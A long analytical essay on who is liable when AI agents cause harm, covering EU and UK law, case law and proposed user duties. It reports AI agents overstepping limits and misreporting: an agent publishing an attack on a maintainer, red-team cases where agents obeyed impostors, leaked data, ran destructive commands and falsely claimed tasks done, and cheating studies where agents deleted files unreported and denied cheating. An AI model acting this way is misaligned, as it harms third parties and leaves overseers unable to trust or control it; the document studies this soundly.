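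A "substantial modification" is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment of the system, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. If a recruitment firm sets a general office agent to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of that particular system in place of the original company. The original company must still cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

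Article 25 is a useful model because it moves responsibility to whoever makes the important change and names that party in advance. But it covers only high-risk systems, so rewriting a coding agent's instructions to make it more combative would not trigger it, however predictable the result. It is also unclear how far the article applies to private use. A private person is not a "deployer" under the Act, but might count as an "other third party" if they substantially changed a high-risk system for their own use.

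EU law treats the self-employed consultant as a deployer because she uses the agent for work. It doesn't treat the woman on holiday as one, though neither can change how the agent behaves. It is reasonable to expect more of the consultant, who profits from the agent and can insure against mistakes as a business cost. If she also used an agent to answer her own customers, the CMA's guidance would make her responsible to them for what it told them. But she is still not the right person to answer for how the travel agent treats strangers, because the company that built it controls it. Moving liability to her simply because she was working would give that company less reason to fix the fault.

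### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The software maintainer Yao describes is Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. He turned away the agent, MJ Rathbun, because the project wanted a human involved in each contribution. The agent's blog post drew on his past work and accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy.

Shambaugh gave his account on his blog, and the agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The operator described the project as a social experiment and denied ordering the attack. The agent ran on OpenClaw in a virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. After the post appeared, the operator left the agent running for about six days.

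The standing instructions, which Shambaugh published, were a short description of a personality in ordinary English, with lines such as "Don't stand down". They contained no elaborate trick to defeat a model's safeguards. The operator could not say where some of the lines had come from, because an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions.

The operator could have changed the agent, switched it off at any time, and read everything it published. No company was in that position. Each developer supplied a model for part of the work, and OpenClaw's creators had given away a program they did not run. So if anyone was the accountable deployer, it was the operator, who had not asked for the attack and may not have expected it.

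The operator may have been careless in telling the agent to stand up for itself, but that doesn't explain the six days when they were the person best placed to stop it. Plenty of people would give an assistant that instruction without imagining that it would investigate a stranger. The agent's tendency to do so presumably came partly from the models, which is a good reason to keep questioning the developers.

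The naming condition failed most clearly, because Shambaugh did not know whom to complain to. An operator who wants to stay anonymous is unlikely to join a voluntary register. Websites could do more by refusing agents that nobody vouches for. The authorisation that agents would show websites under Warner's bill might serve this purpose if it led back to a person or company that a victim could identify. Such a check would also end anonymous use of agents on those sites, even for people with good reasons not to give their names.

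### Agents that take orders from strangers

In the Shambaugh case, one person set up the agent and gave it its task. Shapira and colleagues studied what happens when other people can also give an agent instructions. They set up six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat server and unrestricted command-line access to their own machines. The team had twenty AI researchers interact with the agents for two weeks and encouraged attempts to break them.

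The study separates three roles. The "owner" sets up the agent and can change or revoke its permissions, the "provider" supplies the model, and a "non-owner" is anyone else who talks to the agent. Agents obeyed non-owners without authorisation, disclosed sensitive information and carried out destructive commands. Some attacks involved impersonating the owner. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its whole email client to keep a secret, without properly checking that the sensitive information was gone. In several cases, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished.

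The study does not show how often such failures happen. It was exploratory, the participants were trying to cause trouble, and a single success was enough to demonstrate a weakness. The agents also resisted some attacks, including a request to help fake emails. They were not especially independent, since people prompted most of what they did. Even so, an agent with an email address will receive messages from strangers, some of whom will be hostile.

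The results suggest that an agent may not have a single user. A stranger in a chat room who persuades someone else's agent to delete files has given it a task, but did not launch it and cannot change its permissions or read its logs. The stranger may well have done wrong, and the victim may have a claim against them, but they are not an accountable deployer, because they meet none of the four conditions and may be impossible to trace.

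The owner is a better candidate for accountability, but not always a fair one. An owner decides who can message the agent and what it can access, and the agents Shapira and colleagues studied had far more access than most tasks require. But the researchers also judged that these agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to the owner. An owner can't fix that by writing better instructions, particularly if the agent can rewrite them after talking to a stranger.

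If a company had sold and hosted these agents, it should have been responsible for their failure to tell an owner from an impostor, because it could have required a proper identity check before any destructive command. The owners in the study had no such company and chose the software, permissions and chat server themselves. An owner who made the same choices in an ordinary home would be the deployer.

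## Where running the agent ends and the user's own part begins

Naming an accountable deployer doesn't settle which duties the deployer has. The UK's self-driving law separates duties by whether they concern "the way in which a vehicle is driven". For software, the equivalent would be the way the agent carries out its task. Duties about this, such as staying out of strangers' hotel bookings, are operational. Non-operational duties concern what surrounds the task, such as its purpose, the accounts the agent may use and the reporting of harm.

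### Driving a car and carrying out a task

The line works for cars because driving is much the same whatever the journey is for. A car should stop at a red light whether its passenger is going to a wedding or a burglary. A car also has only a few controls, and traffic law has long set out how to use them. An AI agent's controls are less obvious. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute, leaves open whether agents have any equivalent of steering, accelerating and braking.

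For software, the line between running the agent and the user's own part has to depend much more on who chose a step than on what type of step it was. A lawmaker would have trouble drawing it from a list of what agents do, such as opening web pages, writing messages, running code and moving money, because any of these can be the user's own act. If the woman in the Lisbon case dictates an insulting email to the hotel and the agent sends it, the insult is her act. But if she only asks the agent to complain and it invents an accusation against the receptionist, the agent made the accusation. Driving is different because speeding is always part of driving, while sending an email can be either part of running the agent or the user's own act.

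On this reading, "the way the agent carries out its task" means the steps the agent chose for itself. Exploiting the flaw in the hotel's website was operational, because the woman asked only for a room. If she had told the agent to log in with a password she had found, that step would have been hers, even though the agent entered the password.

Proving who chose a step is harder than proving that a self-driving feature was on, because somebody has to read the log. Yao proposes that courts put four questions to it about the harmful step:

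- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect that goal to the step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary, for example by affecting a third party, without the user's confirmation?

In the Lisbon case, a chain connects the goal to the step, because cancelling the reservation got the woman her room. Yao would treat this as an unauthorised means to an authorised end and compare the agent to a contractor who uses bad methods. If the agent had mined cryptocurrency on the hotel's servers, nothing would have connected that to the booking. Yao would release the user from all liability for the mining and hold the developer strictly liable.

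This test relies partly on the agent's own record of its reasons, which is its weakness. Kolt (2026) cautions in *Governing AI Agents* that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it actually operates. Records of clicks, payments and approvals are better evidence.

### The argument from control

Why should a user not be liable for steps the agent chose? The usual answer is an argument from control:

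1. Liability for an act should follow control over it.
2. The more autonomous an agent is, the less control its user has.
3. So the more autonomous the agent is, the less its user should be liable for what it does.

In employment law, an employer is responsible for an employee because it controls how the work is done as well as the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies this reasoning to software. A system that calls one fixed function is under its deployer's control, but the comparison fits less well for an agent that decides whether, when and in what order to act. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), regulators face a similar problem because they designed their rules for activities that humans control.

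Building on a workshop paper by Smakman, Soder and colleagues (2024), Interface makes the fullest case for applying the argument to AI agents. It takes the UK's vehicle law as its model and sorts agents into five levels of autonomy based on how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and which tools and environments they can reach. It uses "developer" to mean everyone who builds the AI model or the agent.

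| Level | Kind of agent | Who is liable, in the brief's summary | Who is liable, in its main text | Is strict liability suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Narrow tasks, close oversight | Mostly the user | Mostly the user | Probably not |
| 3 | Intermediate | Starting to shift to developers | Mostly the user | Probably not |
| 4 | Broad goals, perhaps with built-in checks | Starting to shift to developers | Shifting away from the user | Depends on the checks |
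| 5 | Open-ended goals, minimal human involvement | Developers bear more | Shifting away from the user | Possibly |

The summary and the main text are inconsistent about level 3, which matters because many commercial products may belong there. Interface suggests that an agent with explicit control points, such as user approval for payments, would be at level 3 or 4. It also accepts that nobody can reliably measure an agent's autonomy in realistic conditions.

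The UK's 2024 vehicle Act has nothing like this five-step scale, although Interface describes the UK's vehicle Acts as using levels of autonomy. A car either passes the self-driving test or does not, and the user has immunity only if it has passed. A single threshold gives less detail than five levels, but users can at least find out whether their car meets it.

Interface proposes reducing users' liability but keeping some of it even at level 5, so that they still take care in choosing and overseeing an agent.

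In *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025), Stamp extends the UK Act into a general model for autonomous systems, including those used in healthcare and weapons. A company would need authorisation before selling a system, and would face sanctions for giving the regulator false information. While the system ran autonomously, the company would be responsible for any offences and the user would be immune. The user would become responsible again after a clear handover. An independent agency would investigate incidents.

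Stamp's main concern is regulatory capture, in which companies come to influence the bodies meant to regulate them. Technology companies know far more about their products than regulators do. Stamp argues that assigning responsibilities before anything goes wrong gives companies less room to use that advantage afterwards.

In 2018, an Uber test car in autonomous mode hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the operator in the car, Rafaela Vasquez, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Stamp argues that under a law like the UK's, it would have been very difficult to prosecute Vasquez for being distracted, because a user-in-charge does not have to watch the road.

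But Vasquez would have had that immunity only if the car had been authorised, and Stamp also argues that the car should not have been authorised if Uber had disclosed its flaws. Without authorisation, Vasquez would have been an ordinary driver. The case is a better argument for checking products in advance than for user immunity on its own. Most AI agents go on sale without such a check, so copying only the Act's immunity would leave out the authorisation requirement, which might have saved Herzberg.

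### Should liability follow control?

Kolt mainly objects that a control test rewards people for giving up control. He quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". For example, a shop manager might approve every message the shop's agent sends to customers. If the manager turns the approvals off, a strict control test makes the shop less liable for the next false message, even though false messages are now more likely.

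Kolt would instead ask how far each party could have prevented the harm beforehand, and what resources it has to put things right afterwards. The ability to prevent harm beforehand is also a form of control, so the objection mainly defeats tests that look only at the moment of harm. The shop had no control over the false message as it went out, but it did control whether messages needed approval. Considering resources makes sense between companies, which can insure themselves. It is harder to justify between individuals, because it would make a rich user more liable than a poor one for the same mistake.

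The law also sometimes makes people liable because they lost control. Under Britain's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable for harm it does after escaping, even if the keeper was not careless. Krook suggests a similar law for users who know their agent is dangerous and lose control of it. A user whose agent had never behaved dangerously before would not be liable. Random, sporadic misbehaviour would be hard to know about, but Krook thinks that in many cases users may well know of the danger. Unlike an animal, an agent has a company behind it that can correct every copy it hosts, so a rule aimed only at the user would miss whoever is best able to fix the problem.

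Courts and policymakers consider more than control. IMDA suggests that risk should also be allocated according to who benefits from the agent and how reasonable it was to rely on it. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* found no court case directly on the question. In related cases, courts have focused on whoever designed, deployed, authorised, used or benefited from the software, rather than on the software itself. A user who had no control over a step may still have authorised the task and benefited from it.

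Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Interface. He starts from Promise Theory, which models systems whose parts make their own decisions. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service is responsible for choosing to accept it. An agent does not have to act on its language model's output, and a person does not have to use the agent, so the user bears the "final responsibility" for deciding to use the service.

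This is less hard on users than it sounds, because Burgess also makes the agent responsible for shielding the user from harm and for resolving any problems involving third parties. An agent can't owe anyone money, so that responsibility would have to fall on whoever built or owns it. If that is the builder, the user answers for the decision to use the agent and the builder answers for what it then does, which is close to a division between non-operational and operational duties.

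Burgess is less convincing on terms and conditions. He acknowledges that people accept them with little thought, but still says that accepting them makes the user responsible for safe use, except for serious bugs. The Downstream Principle would also make the hotel responsible for the cancellation in the Lisbon case, because its website received the agent's request and let it through. That is an odd result, since the hotel may have been careless about security, but this hardly excuses the party that exploited the flaw.

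### The control that users keep

Users can often choose how autonomous an agent is. Many agents can either ask before each important action or run without asking, and the same agent may do both in one afternoon. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) accounts for this better than Interface's classification because it defines its five levels by the user's role and describes the control available in each role. A court using either scheme would need to know the agent's level when it took the harmful step, which may differ from the advertised level.

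Yao treats switching an agent to autonomous mode as the user's decision to relax control. That decision can raise the user's share of the fault if the user understood the risk and gave permission that was specific and proportionate to that risk. But it does not authorize everything the agent then does. Someone who lets an agent send replies by itself has not agreed to let it invent damaging claims about other people. Yao would still call a product that did so defective unless it gave specific warnings, had narrower permissions or checked with the user again.

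Letting an agent run unattended is not careless in itself, since that is usually the point of having one. *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares users to employers, who cannot watch everything their staff do. If users had to monitor every decision, the effort would outweigh the agent's value.

Users also keep some control through how they word their instructions. Unlike a passenger's choice of destination, which doesn't affect how hard a car brakes, a user's instruction can affect everything an agent does. One of the standing instructions of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was "Don't stand down". It described a way of working rather than a task, and the way an agent works is what an operational duty is supposed to cover. A user can therefore be partly responsible for a step they never saw and would not have approved.

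This is a problem for the operational line, though human agents also receive incomplete or ambiguous instructions. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that computer science and law both have ways of dealing with such instructions. Kolt explains that American law requires an agent to interpret instructions reasonably, in light of what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask for clarification. If the law expected companies to build AI agents to that standard, a company would remain responsible when a user's phrasing was clumsy or forceful. Users would answer for their wording only when a reasonable person could see that it invited harm.

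Autonomy also makes some of the user's earlier choices more important. An agent that asks before every payment can do little damage with a company credit card, but one that never asks can spend up to the limit. The user has less control over the second agent's steps but still decides whether to give it the card. The argument from control therefore supports reducing the user's liability only for the agent's steps as autonomy increases, not for the decisions that made those steps possible.

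### No fixed territory and no official approval

A self-driving car has an operating domain, the roads and conditions its makers designed it for. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) uses this domain to set the limits of the user's liability. Where the user is not expected to intervene, they are liable only if the car leaves that domain or they ask the system to disengage.

A general-purpose agent has no comparable boundary. The browser it uses to book a hotel can also access a bank account or a hospital's patient portal, and its developer can't test it on everything it might find. Interface acknowledges this limit to the comparison with cars. The problem is smaller for a specialised product, such as a refund agent that works only inside one shop's software. A law could draw the line for that agent almost as clearly as for a car, so it would make sense to try user immunity on products like that first.

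The lack of official approval also affects what the law can expect of users. The owner of an authorised car need not judge whether its software is safe, because the government has done so, but no authority gives users of ordinary agents that assurance. Interface concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent and that developers must give them clear information about its abilities and safety. A bank can be expected to test an agent before buying it, but a person booking a holiday can do little more than read the company's description and perhaps some reviews, so the law should not demand much more of them. Interface still wants users to have some duty to choose carefully, because people who believed they were "off the hook" might launch very autonomous agents carelessly.

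### Three questions for sorting a duty

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes giving responsibility to the party best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's authority, for missing logs and for ignoring a withdrawal of permission. The account holder would answer for fraudulent instructions, unlawful uses and knowingly overriding required warnings. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, likewise ask who is best able to prevent harm. The difficulty is that different parties may be best placed at different times. It helps to take each duty separately and ask three narrower questions:

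- Who could act at the moment when the duty applied?
- Who had the information needed to see the danger?
- Who could have prevented the harm most cheaply?

If the answers point to different parties, the law should first rule out anyone who could not have acted, because giving them a duty they cannot perform would not prevent harm. Among the rest, it should generally choose whoever could have prevented the harm with the least effort and expense, provided that party had the necessary information or could easily have obtained it.

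Vague instructions are the most common problem. Yao recounts a *New York Times* report from March 2026 about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, while he slept. He could not intervene then, but the company's safeguards could have. He knew what he could afford, while the company could foresee that an agent able to negotiate might agree to a price. He could have typed a spending limit in seconds, but many people would not think to do so when asking for a meeting. The company could make the agent ask before any large commitment, and would need to build that check only once for all its customers. The duty to ask before committing a user to such a sum is therefore operational, and the user's part is to give a truthful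 budget if the agent asks for one.

Kolt discusses a much vaguer instruction, to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. It does not specify the website, the customers or the marketing methods. The company should still be responsible for keeping the agent's methods lawful, because the user cannot list every method to avoid. But a user who sets such an ambitious target has more reason than Heyneman to expect trouble.

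An impossible deadline involves two duties, one for the company and one for the user. Suppose a charity manager tells an agent at half past four to collect signed consent forms from 300 donors by five o'clock. Most donors do not reply, so the agent forges the missing signatures. Only the company's safeguards could have stopped the forgery as it happened, so the duty to report failure honestly is operational. But when the manager set the task, she knew that donors rarely answer within half an hour, and she could easily have allowed another week. She should have a separate duty not to set a task that she knows nobody can do honestly. Her breach of that duty would not excuse the company. Companies should aim to build agents that do not act dishonestly under pressure, just as a well-designed self-driving car does not speed because its passenger is late for a train.

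When a user gives an agent more access than it needs, the user's responsibility depends on which permissions the product offers. A man who wants an agent to find last year's flight receipts gives it full access to his email, and it deletes several hundred messages. The company is responsible for the deletion because the agent did it, but the man granted the access. He knew what was in the mailbox, but the company knew that a search requires only permission to read. If the product offered read-only access, he could have prevented the loss with one click, and it is fair to expect that of him. If it offered only full access or none, the company should bear the whole responsibility.

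Companies can push duties onto users by adding more settings. The Law Commissions feared that carmakers would do the same with long terms of use. The best protection is to make the narrowest permission the default, so that a user becomes responsible only by deliberately widening it.

Some agents start other agents to do parts of a task. In the common law that Kolt describes, human agents can normally appoint a subagent only if they have reason to believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. They are responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. The same approach suits software, because a user may not know that the extra agents exist and can hardly stop them one by one. The company can limit their number, pass the user's restrictions on to them and provide a single switch that stops them all. Starting and supervising them are therefore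 operational duties, even when the company's agent brings in one that another company runs. The first company can recover its costs from the second if the second was at fault.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) says it is an open legal question whether whoever is responsible for an agent that directs a swarm of other agents should be strictly liable. It warns that strict liability could discourage people from using agents at all if there are no practical ways to manage and insure the risk. That is a reason to place strict liability on a company that can set limits and buy insurance, rather than on a user who asked an agent to book a hotel room.

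Users take on more responsibility when they connect the agents themselves. If the woman in the Lisbon case links her travel agent to a bargain-hunting program she found on a forum, she may be the only person who knows that the two are working together. Neither supplier can test a combination it has never heard of, but she can disconnect the program at any time. Each supplier should still answer for faults in its own agent, but she should answer for joining them and for leaving them joined after the first sign of trouble.

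## The duties that stay with the user

If the company behind an agent answers for the steps the agent chooses, the user still makes the decisions that surround the task. Seven duties could stay with the user on that basis:

1. give the agent a lawful purpose and honest instructions;
2. choose an agent fit for the task, and launch it only where it is suitable;
3. grant no more access, money and authority than the task needs;
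4. secure the accounts, install updates and leave the safeguards alone;
5. have the right to hand over the data and accounts the agent uses;
6. report harm and keep records;
7. meet obligations that attach to the user personally, such as a lawyer's duty to check a court filing.

Existing law contains something close to each of these duties, although much of it was written for drivers, householders and businesses. The more care the law requires from someone with no technical training, the heavier the duties are.

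### How much care to expect from a layperson

IMDA's working group discussed this using a fictional user called Alice. She gives her personal assistant agent access to an online document with her phone number and card details, including a spending limit. With every new task, she tells the agent to ask before it buys anything or opens sensitive data she has not already cleared. One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service that holds her document is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and accidentally makes other customers' files public. Some of those customers have their identities stolen. According to the agent's written reasoning, it would normally have asked Alice first, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

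Alice was more careful than most people would be. The group suggested that the law could judge users of a general-purpose agent sold to the public by what a "reasonable non-technical user" would be likely to do. Separate standards for different skill levels seemed unwieldy, though courts could adjust the standard in a particular case, as they do for executive and non-executive directors. The group did not decide how many of Alice's precautions the standard would require.

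English law has applied a similar standard to home repairs. In *Wells v Cooper* (1958), a delivery man fell when a door handle fitted by the householder came off as he pulled it. The Court of Appeal judged the householder against a reasonably competent carpenter doing a small job of that kind, not a professional working under contract, and found him not liable. His own skill did not affect the standard. Under the same approach, a court would make no special allowance for a user who is unusually bad with computers, but it would not expect an ordinary user to think like an engineer.

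The word "likely" weakens the group's wording. Most people may well click "allow all" without reading further, and a standard based on what people usually do would excuse them. A better standard would be what a careful person without training would do with the information on the screen. A user can also be a layperson about software but an expert in the task. An accountant who knows nothing about language models still has no excuse for missing an obvious error in a tax return.

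How a careful layperson acts also depends on what the company has explained. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to tell users what the agent can do, what data it can reach, what they are responsible for and whom to contact if it malfunctions. The framework treats this information as enough for people who deal with an organisation's agent, such as customers. Employees who use agents in their own work should also receive training, including on common failures such as an agent getting stuck in a loop after an error. In return, they should follow the organisation's policies and report faults promptly.

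Like the employee, people with a personal agent have an agent that acts for them, but like the customer, they get no training. The law should not expect a trained employee's judgement from them. A company that wants better judgement from its users could teach them in the product, for example with a short explanation when they first connect a bank card.

### A lawful purpose and honest instructions

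The user must not set the agent an unlawful task or lie to it about facts that affect what it does. Suppose a tenant falsely tells an agent that her landlord has agreed to end the lease early, and the agent cancels the rent payments. Only the tenant could have known the claim was false, because the company that deployed the agent sees an ordinary instruction and has no practical way to check it.

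The UK's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012 is a useful precedent. It requires people buying insurance to take reasonable care not to misrepresent facts to the insurer. They do not have to volunteer information the insurer never asked for, and whether they took enough care depends partly on how clear its questions were. A rule for users of AI agents could work the same way, so a user would not break it by forgetting to mention something the agent never asked about.

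The duty becomes too heavy when a task is unlawful for a reason few people know. A Londoner might ask an agent to let her flat to tourists all year, unaware that she generally needs planning permission to do so for more than 90 nights a year. She would still have to comply with planning law, but she should not lose her protection from liability for everything else the agent does, especially if the company sells the agent for holiday lets and could have built in the limit. Users who knowingly order something unlawful are a different case, because they have themselves done wrong.

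### Choosing an agent and a suitable task

The user should pick an agent that its maker offers for the kind of work involved, and not give it tasks where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. IMDA's group lists use outside an agent's approved purposes as a possible user error. The user usually knows the stakes better than the company does. The company may see no difference between a haircut and a hospital appointment that someone waited eight months for. IMDA's framework lists factors for judging whether a task suits an agent, and a layperson could apply at least two of them: how much error the task can tolerate, and how easily someone could reverse the result.

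The law already expects something similar of people who hire contractors. In England and Wales, under the Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, occupiers are generally not liable to visitors for a contractor's faulty building or repair work if they acted reasonably in hiring the contractor and took reasonable steps to check its competence and work. How much they have to check depends on how technical the work is. In *Haseldine v Daw* (1941), the owner of a block of flats was not liable for a lift that fell, because he had hired competent engineers and could not judge their work himself. In *Woodward v Mayor of Hastings* (1945), a school was liable for a step that a cleaner had left icy, because checking a step for ice takes no expertise.

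An agent's tendency to cheat is more like the lift than the step. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. One agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

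A gap that wide makes the choice of model important, but a consumer would struggle to act on it. The developer's name is a poor guide, because Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The company selling an agent may not say which model it runs on, and may change the model later. Tests also differ in what they count. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts actions that go outside the permitted scope or break an explicit rule, and treats its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

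How often an agent cheats can also change with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied agents that rarely cheated when working alone. After they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% of them cheated. A user who carefully chose an honest agent could therefore end up with a dishonest one by having it work with agents whose cheating is accepted.

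If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating on each task, the chance of it cheating at least once in 100 tasks would be about 55%. The real figure may be lower, because many everyday tasks probably offer less temptation to cheat than the test scenarios. But a user who chose the best agent available would still need other precautions.

Whoever chose the model should therefore be the one to look up a technical tracker. That is usually the company that built the agent, but it can also be a business that picks its own model or someone who sets up OpenClaw at home. If companies had to display a standard cheating rate where they sell an agent, ordinary users could also be expected to notice a very bad rate.

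Users have less excuse once they have seen an agent fail. The Automated Vehicles Act makes it an offence to set off in an obviously dangerous car. A software version of that offence would cover a shopkeeper who relaunched an agent, unchanged, the day after it sent abusive replies to customers.

### Limiting access, money and authority

Under the third duty, the user would give the agent only the access it needs for the job, cap its spending and disconnect it afterwards. Interface recommends guidelines on what users should be responsible for configuring. The company could set a low default spending limit, but only the user knows that they pay their rent with a particular card.

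Data protection law already requires organisations to use only the personal data they need for their purpose. IMDA's framework applies the same idea to agents, advising organisations to give each one only the tools and data it needs. For instance, a coding assistant with up-to-date documentation may not need to search the web.

Limiting an agent's access is more dependable than instructing it to behave. A spending cap that the bank enforces, for example, works even if the agent ignores it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. It reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and for four models the added instructions made cheating more common. It is therefore reasonable to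 ask users to state their limits, but not to blame them when an agent ignores what they wrote.

Limits on deletion may be especially useful. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Of these, 622 involve destructive actions, 237 involve unauthorised access and 49 involve misuse of credentials. The reports are unverified and come largely from sites that programmers use, so they do not show how often ordinary users have these problems.

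These precautions protect users better than they protect strangers. Alice's spending limit could have saved her from a large bill, but it did not protect the people whose files the agent exposed. The agent attacked the cloud service through a browser, which it needed for almost everything she asked, so the company would still have to prevent that kind of behaviour.

The duty is too much to expect of a layperson when the product gives an agent control of a whole computer or describes permissions in technical language. Users can still take a few simple precautions, such as giving the agent its own email address or a prepaid card.

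### Passwords, updates and safeguards

Users should protect the account that controls the agent, install security updates and leave the safeguards switched on. Only the user can keep a password private, and a company cannot always update software on a machine it does not control. But if the company runs the agent on its own servers, it can install the updates itself, so users should not have that duty.

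The closest existing rule again concerns self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a motor insurer can limit what it pays an insured person whose accident resulted directly from a missed safety-critical update, but only if the person knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that the update was safety-critical. The same condition would suit AI agents. A layperson would get fair warning from a notice such as "this update stops strangers from taking over your agent", but not from a version number alone.

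Missing routine maintenance can be very expensive. In a Singapore case that IMDA discusses, the cryptocurrency exchange operator Quoine failed to update some security credentials and lost access to outside market prices. Its system then made trades at about 250 times the market rate, and the court held Quoine to them. Quoine was a professional operator, so the case is not evidence that users are better at maintenance than companies are.

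Lawmakers have already moved some security work from consumers to manufacturers. The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 and its regulations ban universal default passwords on connected devices such as smart speakers. Manufacturers must also publish how long they will provide security updates. A similar rule for agents would leave users with few security tasks. Deliberately disabling a safeguard deserves a stricter response than forgetting an update.

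### Other people's data and accounts

A company that receives a valid password can't tell whether its customer owns the mailbox or is a former assistant who still has the login. The user can tell, so they should have to make sure they are entitled to give the agent access. Similarly, under IMDA's framework, people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves.

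Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to access data on a computer while knowing that the access is unauthorised, and using an agent to do it is unlikely to make a difference. People who use agents at work also have duties under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. A freelancer who handles personal data on a client's behalf is usually a "processor", and a processor needs the client's written authorisation before bringing in another processor. The company that runs the agent may well be one. The UK GDPR exempts purely personal and household activities.

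This duty could easily become impossible to perform. Almost every mailbox contains messages from hundreds of people, and nobody could ask them all for consent before letting an agent search it for a train ticket. For private users, the duty should cover only the permission of the account's owner and material that the user knows to be confidential. It would also be unrealistic to expect them to read each website's terms to see whether it allows agents. The company could check the major sites once for all its customers.

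### Reporting harm and keeping records

The company may have a full log of what an agent did and still not know that the agent harmed anyone. In the Lisbon case, the log would show a cancelled reservation, but the hotel would probably complain to the woman. She should pass the complaint on promptly so that the company can stop the agent from doing the same to others. She should also keep the complaint, her receipts and her instructions, and not delete the agent's history once she knows about the harm.

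Drivers have a comparable duty. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, a driver who has not exchanged details after an accident must report it to the police as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours. Organisations must tell the data protection regulator about a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

A duty to report every mistake would burden users too much and send the company too many trivial complaints. The classifier in Reward Hacking in the Wild rated about 41% of the collected incidents as causing no real damage and 38% as causing recoverable losses. A duty limited to the two more serious categories would cover about a fifth of the incidents. A simpler rule for laypeople would require a report whenever someone else has been injured or has lost money, data or property.

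The duty should begin when the user learns of the harm, because asking the agent is an unreliable way to find out. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* describes AISI's cybersecurity tests of five leading models. When AISI asked afterwards about cheating, the models acknowledged doing something wrong less than half the time. A user who asks an agent whether everything went well and believes the answer has not necessarily been careless.

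Users may also keep quiet if they fear that they will lose their immunity by making a report. The law could reduce this fear by guaranteeing that an honest report would not itself count against them.

### Professional duties, tax and licences

Some duties come from the user's role and stay the same whatever tool the user chooses. Courts have applied this to lawyers who filed AI-generated text without checking it. In *Mata v Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and stood by them when questioned. The judge accepted that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but held them responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

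Lawyers must check what they put before a court, whether it comes from a client, a trainee or an agent. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a 2025 case in the High Court in London, the client had done the legal research himself with the help of AI, and his solicitor relied on it. Of the 45 authorities they cited, 18 did not exist. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator, even though it was the client who had used the AI.

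Tribunals may be more lenient with laypeople. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer who represented herself cited nine invented decisions. The tribunal accepted that she did not know they were false or how to check them, and she lost her appeal for other reasons. A lawyer could hardly have given the same explanation, since finding and checking cases is part of a lawyer's job.

A company cannot take over these duties by promising that its agent is accurate. The company may owe the lawyer compensation if the agent invents a case, but the court has authorised the lawyer, not the software, to appear. Similarly, people in England and Wales generally need authorisation to conduct someone else's lawsuit, and an unqualified person does not acquire it by having an agent write the documents.

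Taxpayers remain responsible for their returns. In the UK, someone who took reasonable care can avoid a penalty for an error but still has to pay the correct tax. A layperson who uses an AI agent should check that the income and expenses are right, because those are facts about their own life. It would be unreasonable to expect them to check how the agent applied an obscure tax relief.

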